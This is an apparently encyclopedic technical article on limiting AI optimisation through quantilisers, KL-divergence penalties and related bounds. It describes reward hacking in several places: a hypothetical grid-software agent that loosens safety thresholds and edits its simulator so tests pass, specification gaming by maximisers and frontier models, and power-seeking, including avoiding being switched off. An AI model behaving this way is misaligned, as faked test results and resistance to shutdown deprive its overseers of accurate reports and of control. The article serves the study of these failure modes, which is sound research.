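# Keeping AI outcomes close to a reference distribution: quantilisers, impact measures and relative-complexity constraints

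## What it means to keep an optimiser close to a baseline

Keeping an AI close to a reference distribution is a strategy in AI safety research for handling goals that nobody can specify exactly. Designers give a goal-directed AI a score to optimise, called the proxy utility (written U), which only approximates what they want. They can try to improve the score, or they can accept that it will stay imperfect and limit how far the AI may move from a baseline that people already find tolerable. The baseline might be the way people do a task today, the behaviour of an existing AI model, or the state the world would be in if nobody had switched the AI on.

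The limit can take several forms. A quantiliser chooses at random from the better-scoring part of ordinary behaviour. Developers of language models often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. Impact measures penalise changes to the world, or to what the AI could achieve in it. Other proposals restrict how complex the results may be relative to the baseline. Still others have the AI hand control to a trusted human mentor when it is not confident.

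### Why the highest score can be a bad sign

A maximiser is an agent that picks whatever option has the highest proxy utility. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. A text generator has three possible outputs for a given prompt:

| Output | Probability in ordinary use | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
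| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature on which C scores very high. Without optimisation, the generator's outputs have an average acceptability of about 0.74. A maximiser always produces C, whose acceptability is 0.4. The designer would have had little warning from ordinary use, because A and B make up 98% of the outputs and the proxy ranks those two correctly.

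Researchers discuss such failures as cases of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with later rewording this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern with popularising that version. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, of which the regressional and extremal forms matter most for limits on optimisation.

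Random error in the measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose the measure equals the goal plus a random error. An option with a very high measure probably has both a high goal value and a lucky error, so selecting on the measure also selects partly for luck. If goal and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an option that scores 6 points above average on the measure is, on average, only 3 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height and ability are correlated, but the chosen players will fall short of what the general trend predicts. This is disappointing rather than dangerous, since selecting harder still improves the goal in expectation. A designer with a good statistical model can also correct for it by discounting high scores.

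Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the designer fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through data that only looked straight over the observed range, and sometimes because the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can tolerate, so measured speed no longer reliably indicates damage at the speeds that do the most damage. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the measure may show no sign of trouble under weak optimisation and then fail abruptly under strong optimisation.

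The remaining mechanisms are causal Goodhart, where acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, where another agent manipulates the measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from over-optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal, that is, on how quickly very large errors become rare. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does damage. Long tails make the strong case more likely. Intuitively, if huge errors are more common than huge merits, the top-ranked options are mostly there because of their errors.

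The effect also appears in experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a learned score and checked the results against a stronger "gold" score. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that performance on the gold score can eventually fall, both when developers train the model on the learned score and when they only generate many answers and keep the best. The experiments did not cover the adversarial form, because the models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

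### Ordinary behaviour as safe ground

The case for staying close to a baseline depends on bad options being rare and taking skill to find. If they were common, no limit on search would help much.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make this claim explicit. They imagine a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random, untrained settings. It falls over and lies there. Now they imagine a superintelligent robot that maximises a random, untrained score computed from its camera images. It would rearrange the world into whatever scores well, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in. Neither robot has any information about human wishes, so the difference in danger comes entirely from competence. (The paper goes on to prove, under stated conditions, that a capable enough agent with a fixed objective over outcomes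 ends in catastrophe.)

Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get a single code change accepted. A very capable agent scored on outages and simulator tests could find that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch the score against that trick, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

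There is also reason to expect the proxy to be more accurate near ordinary behaviour. The essay *when to use quantilization* gives the example of a teacher who writes a reward function. The teacher may overlook some possible failures, but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same idea to a system built to cure cancer. A careless score might reward raising the rate of some other fatal disease, because that would reduce cancer deaths. Hardly any human researcher would do this, so a baseline built from human actions gives the plan very little weight.

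Keeping an optimiser close to a baseline does not require every ordinary option to be safe. Demski and Garrabrant compare the baseline to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A randomly picked apple is very likely fine, even if you cannot vouch for any particular one. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from, a fair question that the comparison leaves open. The approach has a drawback even when it works, because much of the hope for advanced AI is that it will do things people do not know how to do, and those things are also far from ordinary behaviour.

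### Measuring the distance

Four definitions recur in the mathematics. Most of the numbers come from the output table above. Logarithms are base 2, so results are in bits.

The **reference distribution**, P, is the probability distribution that the AI must stay close to. It can be over actions, policies or outcomes. In the table, P assigns a probability of 0.49 to A, 0.49 to B and 0.02 to C.

The **density ratio** of an option x is Q(x)/P(x), where Q is the distribution that the AI produces. It is the factor by which the AI makes that option more likely. If the AI outputs C half of the time, the ratio for C is 0.5/0.02 = 25. A density-ratio bound caps this ratio for every option. For a quantiliser sampling from the top fraction q, the cap is 1/q.

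**KL divergence.** This is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over what the AI does:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log [Q(x)/P(x)]

An AI that always outputs C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. If the AI instead chooses evenly from a subset of equally likely options, the divergence is log(1/share), where share is the fraction of options in the subset. For a quarter of the options, this is 2 bits.

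A density-ratio bound of k on every option implies a KL divergence of at most log k. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small density ratio on every option, because KL divergence is an average, and a rare option can add little to it even when its ratio is large. Suppose an AI raises one option's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales the others down evenly. That option becomes 1,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence from the baseline is less than 0.01 bits.

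The **conditional Kolmogorov complexity** K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. Let x be the record of 1,000 coin flips and y the same record with every bit inverted. Without y, the shortest program for x will almost certainly need about 1,000 bits. With y, the program only has to invert each bit, which might take 20 or 30 bits depending on the programming language.

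Few strings have short descriptions in any language. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

### Limits on actions, policies and outcomes

P can be a distribution over actions, policies or outcomes, and the choice matters a good deal. An action is a single step, such as one word of an answer. A policy is the rule the AI uses to pick its actions in every situation. An outcome is what happens in the world as a result. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use for their grid example, the environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy.

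Limits on single actions weaken as tasks get longer. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) shows this for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the log of the density ratio can reach r at each token, then the ratio for a whole response of H tokens can reach e^(Hr). With r = 0.01, each step can change a token's probability by only about 1%, but over 1,000 tokens the probability of the whole response can change by a factor of e^10, or roughly 22,000.

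A limit on whole policies carries over to outcomes without this growth. Suppose the AI picks a policy at random and makes no policy more than k times as likely as P does. The probability of an outcome is the sum, over all policies, of the policy's probability times the probability that it leads to that outcome. If the environment responds to each policy as it did under P, only the policy probabilities change, and none grows by more than a factor of k. So no outcome becomes more than k times as likely as under P.

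Designers can also limit the consequences directly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalties on the distribution of actions with penalties on the distribution of states the AI visits. A small change of action in a single state can make a bad state much more likely later, yet barely increase an action penalty. In a blood glucose task, for example, a state penalty keeps the distribution of glucose levels close to the baseline policy's. State penalties did consistently better in the paper's experiments.

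These penalties do not solve the problem, however. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three agents in small grid worlds: one frozen after safe training, one that exploits the flawed score, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty weight ranked the third agent above both of the others. The penalty measures how far an agent moves from the baseline, not whether it does better or worse, and an agent that does the job much better may visit states just as unusual as one that cheats.

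### What counts as a catastrophe

So far "catastrophe" has meant anything very bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it precisely by comparing performance with two reference values.

The baseline value is the value, by the designer's true preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is harmful. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so the definition needs a scale. The second reference point, the orthogonal value, supplies it. This is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, drawn from the simplest possible distribution, where "simplest" means the one with the shortest program. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

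V ≤ η · V(orthogonal) + (1 − η) · V(baseline)

η is the fraction of the way down from the baseline to a world without the benefits of human activity or other conditions that suit people. One example is a toy grid in which a simulated human has been moving towards a preferred spot and would continue to do so. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the further progress. The orthogonal value is zero, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less is at least 0.5-catastrophic.

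A poor position on a grid is not a catastrophe in the everyday sense, so the paper turns to a city that a human has spent a long time constructing in the building game Minecraft. A program of 12 symbols can describe the uniform distribution over all arrangements of blocks, and a world drawn from it would almost certainly contain no city. The authors argue that no other program that short could describe anything the builder would value. This part of the argument is informal, and they leave open whether very simple states tend to be undesirable for some deeper reason.

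More familiar yardsticks fit the purpose less well. An agent that falls short of the best possible performance may still do a lot of good. The worst possible performance describes a malicious agent, whereas the usual worry is an agent that causes destruction as a by-product. The value of random actions varies too much between environments, since they do almost nothing in some and could be ruinous in others. Any proposal that uses random behaviour as its P has the same problem.

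The definition only makes sense where the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. Because it applies to expected performance, a small chance of disaster counts as a small η.

### An example with 1,000-bit plans

A simple model lets us compare different limits using the same numbers. An AI must choose one plan, which is a string of 1,000 bits. P is uniform, so each of the 2^1000 plans has probability 2^-1000. One in 65,536 plans (a share of 2^-16) is catastrophic and leads to an outcome worth the orthogonal value, while every other plan leads to one worth the baseline value. Every catastrophic plan has a higher proxy score than every harmless plan.

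The share of 2^-16 keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of any real risk. Placing all the catastrophes at the top of the ranking is a pessimistic assumption about the proxy, and represents the worst case of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The assumption about P is more optimistic, since it treats almost all ordinary plans as harmless.

If an agent causes catastrophe with probability p, its expected performance lies a fraction p of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value, so p is also its degree of catastrophe η. For an agent that draws one plan at random from P, p is 1/65,536, or about 0.0015%. If the agent instead draws 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest score, p rises to about 1.5%. With 65,536 draws it is 63%, and with a million it is practically 100%. A maximiser, which searches all the plans, causes catastrophe every time.

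An agent can be this dangerous while staying much closer to P than a maximiser does. A maximiser that picks a single plan has a KL divergence of 1,000 bits from P. An agent that chooses evenly among all the catastrophic plans makes each of them only 65,536 times likelier than P does, and its KL divergence is just 16 bits. A limit loose enough to allow a 65,536-fold increase and a divergence of 16 bits therefore allows an agent that causes catastrophe every time.

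## Quantilisers: sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in a 2015 paper for MIRI, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The proposal develops the idea of satisficing, in which an agent looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Satisficing does not specify which good-enough option the agent will take, and MIRI notes that building a maximiser might be an effective way to get a good-enough result. A quantiliser instead chooses at random among the good options, in proportion to their probabilities under P.

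### The procedure

A quantiliser needs a reference distribution P, a proxy utility U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then works as follows:

1. Rank all the options by proxy utility, from highest to lowest. Where an option's consequences are uncertain, use its expected score.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the options' probabilities under P, until the total reaches q. If the last option would push the total above q, include only as much of its probability as fits.
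3. Discard everything else and pick one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to its included probability.

In the three-output text generator from the previous section, C has the highest proxy score, then A, then B. With q = 0.5, the quantiliser includes all of C's probability (0.02) and 0.48 of A's 0.49. It therefore picks C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time, for an average acceptability of 0.88. Ordinary use of the generator gives about 0.74, and a maximiser gives 0.4.

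A smaller q means stronger optimisation, which may or may not help. At q = 0.1 the quantiliser picks C 20% of the time and the average falls to 0.80. At q = 0.04 it picks C half of the time and the average is 0.65, which is worse than not optimising. At q = 0.02 it always picks C, like the maximiser. At q = 1 it reproduces P.

### The bound on expected cost

The quantiliser never includes more of an option's probability than P gives it. Dividing by q, so that the included probabilities add up to one, gives the density-ratio bound:

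Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q

Now let c(x) be the cost of option x. It could be, for example, the amount by which the option leaves the world worse off than doing nothing would. The only requirement is that c(x) is never negative. Then

Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ [P(x)/q] · c(x) = (1/q) · Σ P(x) · c(x)

The expected cost of using the quantiliser is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from P. Choosing from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. This bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so designers do not need to know what the costs are. They only need to believe that the expected cost under P would be tolerable even if multiplied by 1/q.

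This applies to catastrophes if a catastrophic option has a cost of 1 and any other option has a cost of 0, because the expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe. In the model with 1,000-bit plans, one plan in 65,536 is catastrophic, so a quantiliser with q = 1% causes catastrophe with a probability of at most 100 × 2^-16, or about 0.15%. The quantiliser reaches this limit because all the catastrophic plans fall within the top 1%. With q = 0.1% the probability is 1.5%, and with q = 2^-16 it is 100%. Choosing a safe q therefore requires at least a rough idea of how common catastrophes are under P.

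The guarantee comes from fixing the share of P that the AI samples from, rather than a minimum score. An AI told to pick at random among all plans that score within 5% of the best possible score would lose the guarantee, because those plans might make up a tiny share of P. In the 1,000-bit model, they could all be catastrophic.

### Why no other rule with this guarantee scores higher

Taylor also proved that, for a given q, the quantiliser has the highest expected proxy utility of any selection method that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the expected cost under P. The method must meet this bound for every non-negative cost function.

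To prove this, suppose some rule makes an option x more than 1/q times as likely as P does. If the cost function is zero everywhere except at x, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the expected cost under P, which breaks the guarantee. Any rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore satisfy the density-ratio bound for every option. A quantiliser achieves the highest average score possible under that bound by giving the best-scoring option as much probability as the bound allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

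The theorem assumes that the costs could fall on any outputs, so designers who know where the proxy goes wrong can do better. In the three-output example, they could exclude C and always produce A, which would give an acceptability of 0.9. If the proxy's errors grow quickly towards the top of the ranking, it can make sense to cut off the very top, which a quantiliser keeps, as well as the bottom.

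The theorem also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make things worse, in which case the cost bound gives a floor on true performance. If the proxy never underestimates an option's true value, and overestimates it by k on average under P, then a quantiliser's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. For example, if k is 0.1 points and the top 10% of options have an average proxy score of 5, the floor is 5 − 1 = 4. If the top 1% have an average proxy score of 8, the floor is 8 − 10 = −2, which is much lower despite the higher proxy score.

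### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantiliser

The simplest way to approximate a quantiliser is to draw n options from P and keep the one with the highest score. An option x can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most n · P(x). So best-of-n sampling has the same kind of bound as a quantiliser, with n in place of 1/q. In the 1,000-bit model, the best of 100 plans is catastrophic about 0.15% of the time, almost the same as for the 1% quantiliser.

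A 1% quantiliser makes every option in the top 1% exactly 100 times as likely as P does and never picks anything else. Best-of-n spreads the probability more widely. If there are no ties, its density ratio for an option that outscores a share u of P is n · u^(n−1). For n = 100, this is close to 100 at the very top, about 37 at the 99th percentile and practically zero at the median. Best-of-100 therefore picks an option from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. Its choice is at the 99th percentile on average, compared with 99.5 for the quantiliser. The quantiliser does better, as expected from the optimality theorem, since both methods cap the density ratio at 100.

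A designer can get closer to a true quantiliser by drawing 10,000 options, keeping the best 100 and picking one of those at random. The cap of 100 still holds. But all these methods need at least 1/q draws, so they become impractical when q is very small. The AI would then have to search for good options in some other way, and the designer would need to make sure the search stays within the cap.

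For a language model, P can be the model's own distribution over whole responses. The cap then applies to the whole response. Unlike a per-token limit, it does not grow with the number of tokens, but it does grow with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that performance can eventually fall when developers keep the best of many answers. This is compatible with the bound, which allows more harm as n increases.

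Drawing many responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute. *BOND* (2024) describes a way to train a language model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution with a single draw. The training uses each response's rank, which is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The paper estimates this share from a sample of the reference model's responses, which worked well in its experiments even when the sample was small. But the trained model only approximates the best-of-n distribution, so it is no longer guaranteed that each response is at most n times as likely as under the reference model.

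### Quantilising when the reward signal is corrupt

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analysed agents that receive wrong rewards in some states. One of their examples was a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average regret per step does too.

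Without assumptions about the errors, no agent can be sure of doing well. The robot can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and the readings everywhere else are wrong. The paper therefore assumes that only a small share of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are fairly common. For example, at least half of the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have one of 0.9 or more.

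Even then, an agent that maximises the reward it observes can have regret close to 1. An agent that knows about possible corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do just as badly, because it settles on one reward value, which it may find in a corrupt state.

The quantilising agent first wanders around until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If a share s of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √s, and the average regret is at most

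1 − (1 − √s)²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states have a reward that high, so at most about one in 32 of the candidates is corrupt. The agent's average regret is at most about 0.06.

Randomness helps here only because the agent randomises over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues consider a choice among many actions, one of which leads to a good state with a true reward just below 1. All the others lead to the same corrupt state, which has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that randomises its choice of action will almost always end up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. An agent that quantilises over the two states goes to each half of the time, so its regret is only about 0.5.

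The same difficulty arises with policies. Many policies might all collect their reward from one corrupt state, and sampling among them would give no protection. The paper's general version of the agent samples among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. But this agent has to estimate the value of every stationary policy (one that always responds to a given state in the same way), and the paper presents it for theoretical purposes only.

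### Experiments with human demonstrations

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. For each task, Carey ranked a set of human demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared these quantilisers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

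| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the designer wants | Quantilisers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish line quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (a simulated walker) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

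The maximising agents gamed all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the walker leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilisers had higher true performance than the maximisers in every task, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines somewhat obscures this.

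The results also differed from what the theory would suggest. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden part of the designer's goal, a penalty for trapping the ball, can never be positive. Quantilisation therefore has a guarantee only there, yet it did best in Hopper. Carey points to two extra sources of error. The quantilisers were built from a sample of demonstrations rather than from P itself, and the trained network only approximated the distribution it was supposed to reproduce. The samples were also small, since a quarter of 380 pinball games is only 95.

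These are small tests, and *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Specification gaming, the problem it addresses, persists. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gave frontier language models opportunities to game their instructions in eight settings, and all of the models did so at least some of the time. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Common countermeasures applied when the models were run did not fully eliminate it.

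### Too few good plans

A quantiliser's results can only be as good as the better part of P. If one human plan in a million would solve some hard problem, a 1% quantiliser will almost never pick such a plan. The designer could lower q to one in a million, but this would raise the cap on expected cost to a million times the expected cost under P. In the 1,000-bit model, catastrophe is already certain at much larger values of q.

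Critics have argued that a quantiliser is roughly as powerful as a perfect optimiser that can output only a few bits. Picking one of 100 random draws takes about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100), and everything else about the chosen plan comes from P. Some see this as a reason to dismiss quantilisers, since restricting an AI's output is an old proposal that few researchers find satisfying.

One answer is that some tasks only require a modest improvement on what people already do. Designers can also try to make good plans more common. If they want an AI to make a single paperclip, they could provide steel and simple machinery so that many ordinary plans would succeed. Taylor suggested "targeted-impact" quantilisation, which MIRI describes as requiring the AI to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. This could preserve more of the benefits of maximisation elsewhere.

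None of this helps if only harmful plans get a high proxy score. A small q then selects harmful plans and a large q selects mediocre ones, so the designer needs a better proxy.

### Harm that is already common

The bound is a multiple of the harm already in P. If 1% of the plans in P do serious harm and the proxy ranks them highest, a 1% quantiliser does serious harm every time. The guarantee still holds, but it gives no protection here because it caps the probability of serious harm at 100 times 1%, which is 100%.

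The usual reply is that designers should notice common harms and can then penalise them in the proxy or remove them from P. This reply is less convincing for harms that people routinely cause without anyone measuring them.

Whether an action counts as rare also depends on whose behaviour P describes. MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser, because doing so can be very unlikely under P. This works if P describes the behaviour of, say, accountants, but not if it describes that of machine learning engineers, who routinely build systems that maximise a score.

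### Unlimited costs and hidden benefits

A bigger problem arises when ordinary actions have very large effects that nobody can see. Suppose half of the actions in P have a hidden long-term value of +1,000 and the other half have −1,000. These values average to zero, so P looks harmless. But if the proxy happens to rank the bad half higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only bad actions.

This does not violate the cost bound. The bound counts only losses, and the expected loss under P was already 500, so doubling it gives 1,000. The quantiliser keeps the losses but removes the benefits that offset them under P. Taylor raised this possibility herself, suggesting that everyday actions might set off long chains of consequences that a sufficiently capable AI could predict, even though people cannot.

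Carey works out which strategy has the best guaranteed performance under different assumptions about the part of the true value that the proxy leaves out. In each case he assumes that the average of this part under P is no lower than −k.

| Hidden part of the true value | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses have no limit, benefits do | Quantilisation |
| Benefits have no limit, losses do | Maximisation or imitation, depending on the numbers |
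| Neither has a limit | Imitation |

Quantilisation is best in the first case, but even there hidden benefits weaken its guarantee. If these benefits can reach b points, the floor on true performance drops by a further (1/q − 1) · b. With q = 1%, allowing for a hidden benefit of one point lowers the floor by 99 points.

When losses have a limit, a maximiser's worst case is the highest proxy score minus that limit, while imitation's worst case is k below the average score under P. A designer can compare the two figures. When there is no limit in either direction, any departure from P could make a terrible action more likely or a wonderful one less likely, so only exact imitation has a lower bound.

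Mixing maximisation with imitation does not necessarily help. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of proxy utility and similarity to the demonstrations tends to settle on one fixed action. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under P, so the density ratio and the possible loss are both unbounded.

In his essay *when to use quantilization*, Carey argues that an AI with a fully general and autonomous task is in the last row of the table, because its actions could have enormous effects in both directions. For narrower tasks, quantilisation may be worth using if several conditions hold:

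- A modest improvement on the human demonstrators is enough.
- The proxy and the demonstrations between them convey everything important.
- The AI does not make rare but enormous benefits less frequent.
- The proxy distinguishes between common options sharply enough to make it worthwhile to depart from imitation at all.

Carey did not claim that any important task meets these conditions, and thought that experiments would have to decide.

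### When the model of a human is too precise

If P is a prediction of what a particular person would do, better prediction can make the quantiliser less useful. A nearly perfect model might put 99.9% of its probability on a single action. That action then makes up at least 90% of the top 1%, even if all the alternatives score higher, so the quantiliser mostly imitates the person. A poor model gives more variety, but much of it reflects the model's errors rather than the range of things the person might sensibly have done.

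The person could deliberately act at random to add variety, although it is hard to see how anyone would do this well across a large space of complicated plans. A distribution over many people would be broader, but it would include the habits of the less careful ones. Designers could also do without a human model and give each action a higher probability the less it would change what the AI can achieve. The quantiliser would then inherit any flaws in that measure of impact.

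### Power-seeking under a uniform reference

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that some non-maximisers also tend to seek power. The argument is based on counting the goals an agent could have. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying alive, because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

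Their theorem covers any procedure that chooses solely by the expected utility of the possible outcomes, including a quantiliser with a uniform P over outcomes. With q = 0.5, such a quantiliser picks the best of the three outcomes two-thirds of the time and the second best one-third of the time. Survival is more likely than death under four of the six assignments, just as it is for a maximiser. In a realistic environment, an agent that has gained resources or avoided being switched off may be able to reach far more outcomes, which would make the tendency stronger.

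This result is about most utility functions, so it does not imply that any particular quantiliser will seek power. The tendency comes from the choice of P rather than from the quantiliser's selection. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random already survives two-thirds of the time, so gaining power is normal under this P.

Turner and Tadepalli use driving to illustrate the difference between random outcomes and random actions. Driving to a randomly chosen destination takes a competent driver, but turning the steering wheel at random does not. A uniform P over outcomes likewise assumes an agent that can bring about any of them. A P built from human behaviour does not have this problem where people rarely try to seize power, because the quantiliser can make plans to seize power at most 1/q times as likely as they are under P.

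## Penalising divergence from a reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a softer limit than a quantiliser's, in the form of a penalty on KL divergence from P. The AI then maximises

(average of U under Q) − β · KL(Q‖P)

Q is the distribution the AI produces, and β is a positive number the designer chooses. A large β keeps the AI close to P, and as β approaches zero the AI becomes a maximiser.

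### The solution

The best possible Q is P with each option's probability reweighted by its score:

Q*(x) = P(x) · 2^(U(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The base is 2 because the divergence is measured in bits; with natural logarithms, the base would be e. If one option scores β points higher than another, the reweighting doubles the ratio of its probability to the other's.

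Marklund and colleagues prove this without calculus in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log [Q*(x)/P(x)] = U(x)/β − log Z. For any other distribution Q, it follows that

KL(Q‖Q*) = KL(Q‖P) − (average of U under Q)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

(average of U under Q) − β · KL(Q‖P) = β · log Z − β · KL(Q‖Q*)

The left side is the objective, and only the last term on the right depends on Q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so Q* is the unique best choice. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual calculus method for optimising under a constraint.

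Applied to the three-output text generator, where the proxy slightly overrates the poor output C, the formula gives these results:

| β | Probability of C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (ordinary use) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.002 | 98% | 0.41 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first because the AI mostly moves from B to the better output A. After that, it moves from A to C.

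A quantiliser caps the density ratio to the reference policy at 1/q, whatever the scores are. Under a KL penalty, the largest ratio depends on how widely the scores vary, and it has no cap if scores have no upper limit. If they span R points, the ratio can reach 2^(R/β), which is 1,024 for a one-point span and β = 0.1.

The best-known use of the penalty is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and use its score as U. P is usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Each token's penalty is β times the difference between its log-probability under the model being trained and under P. These differences add up to the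 logarithm of the density ratio for the whole response, so their total, averaged over the trained model's responses, is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over responses.

### From actions to outcomes

The penalty applies to the AI's actions, but designers care about their outcomes. If the world responds to each action as it did under P, any limit on the KL divergence between the AI's actions and those under P also holds for the outcomes. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the result in information theory that putting two distributions through the same process cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

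The proof calculates the divergence of action-outcome pairs in two ways. First, it equals the divergence of the actions plus the average divergence of the outcomes given the action. That average is zero because a given action leads to the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. Second, it equals the divergence of the outcomes plus the average divergence of the actions given the outcome. That average cannot be negative, so the divergence of the outcomes is at most that of the actions.

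AI safety researchers sometimes call an agent's KL divergence from a reference its "bits of optimisation". In these terms, an agent cannot apply more bits to a distant target than to its actions, and it may well apply fewer. For example, an agent that always picks one particular 1,000-bit plan applies 1,000 bits to its actions, but if only the first bit of the plan affects the outcome, it applies one bit to the outcome. If an outcome has a probability of 2^-100 under P, an agent needs at least 100 bits to make it certain.

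A small number of bits can still have large effects. Suppose a short command to a remote server would set off a powerful automated process, and the chance of typing that command under P is 2^-100. An agent can then send it with a divergence of 100 bits, and whatever the process does afterwards adds nothing to the divergence. The inequality still holds, because P already gave those consequences a probability of at least 2^-100. If P never takes some action, the divergence is infinite when the AI takes it with any nonzero probability, so the penalty effectively bans that action.

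The guarantee also depends on counting the divergence over the whole sequence of actions, since a limit per step weakens as tasks get longer.

### What an average limit allows

KL divergence is an average, so it only weakly restrains rare options. The model with 1,000-bit plans, where the top-scoring 2^-16 of plans are catastrophic, shows how much this matters.

Suppose an agent causes catastrophe with probability p. The way to do this with the smallest KL divergence is to raise the probability of every catastrophic plan by the same factor and scale all the others down evenly. The divergence is then

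p · log (p / 2^-16) + (1 − p) · log [(1 − p) / (1 − 2^-16)]

The final denominator is practically 1, so this simplifies to

16p − H(p)

where H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log (1 − p) is the entropy of a yes/no event in bits. It is at most 1.

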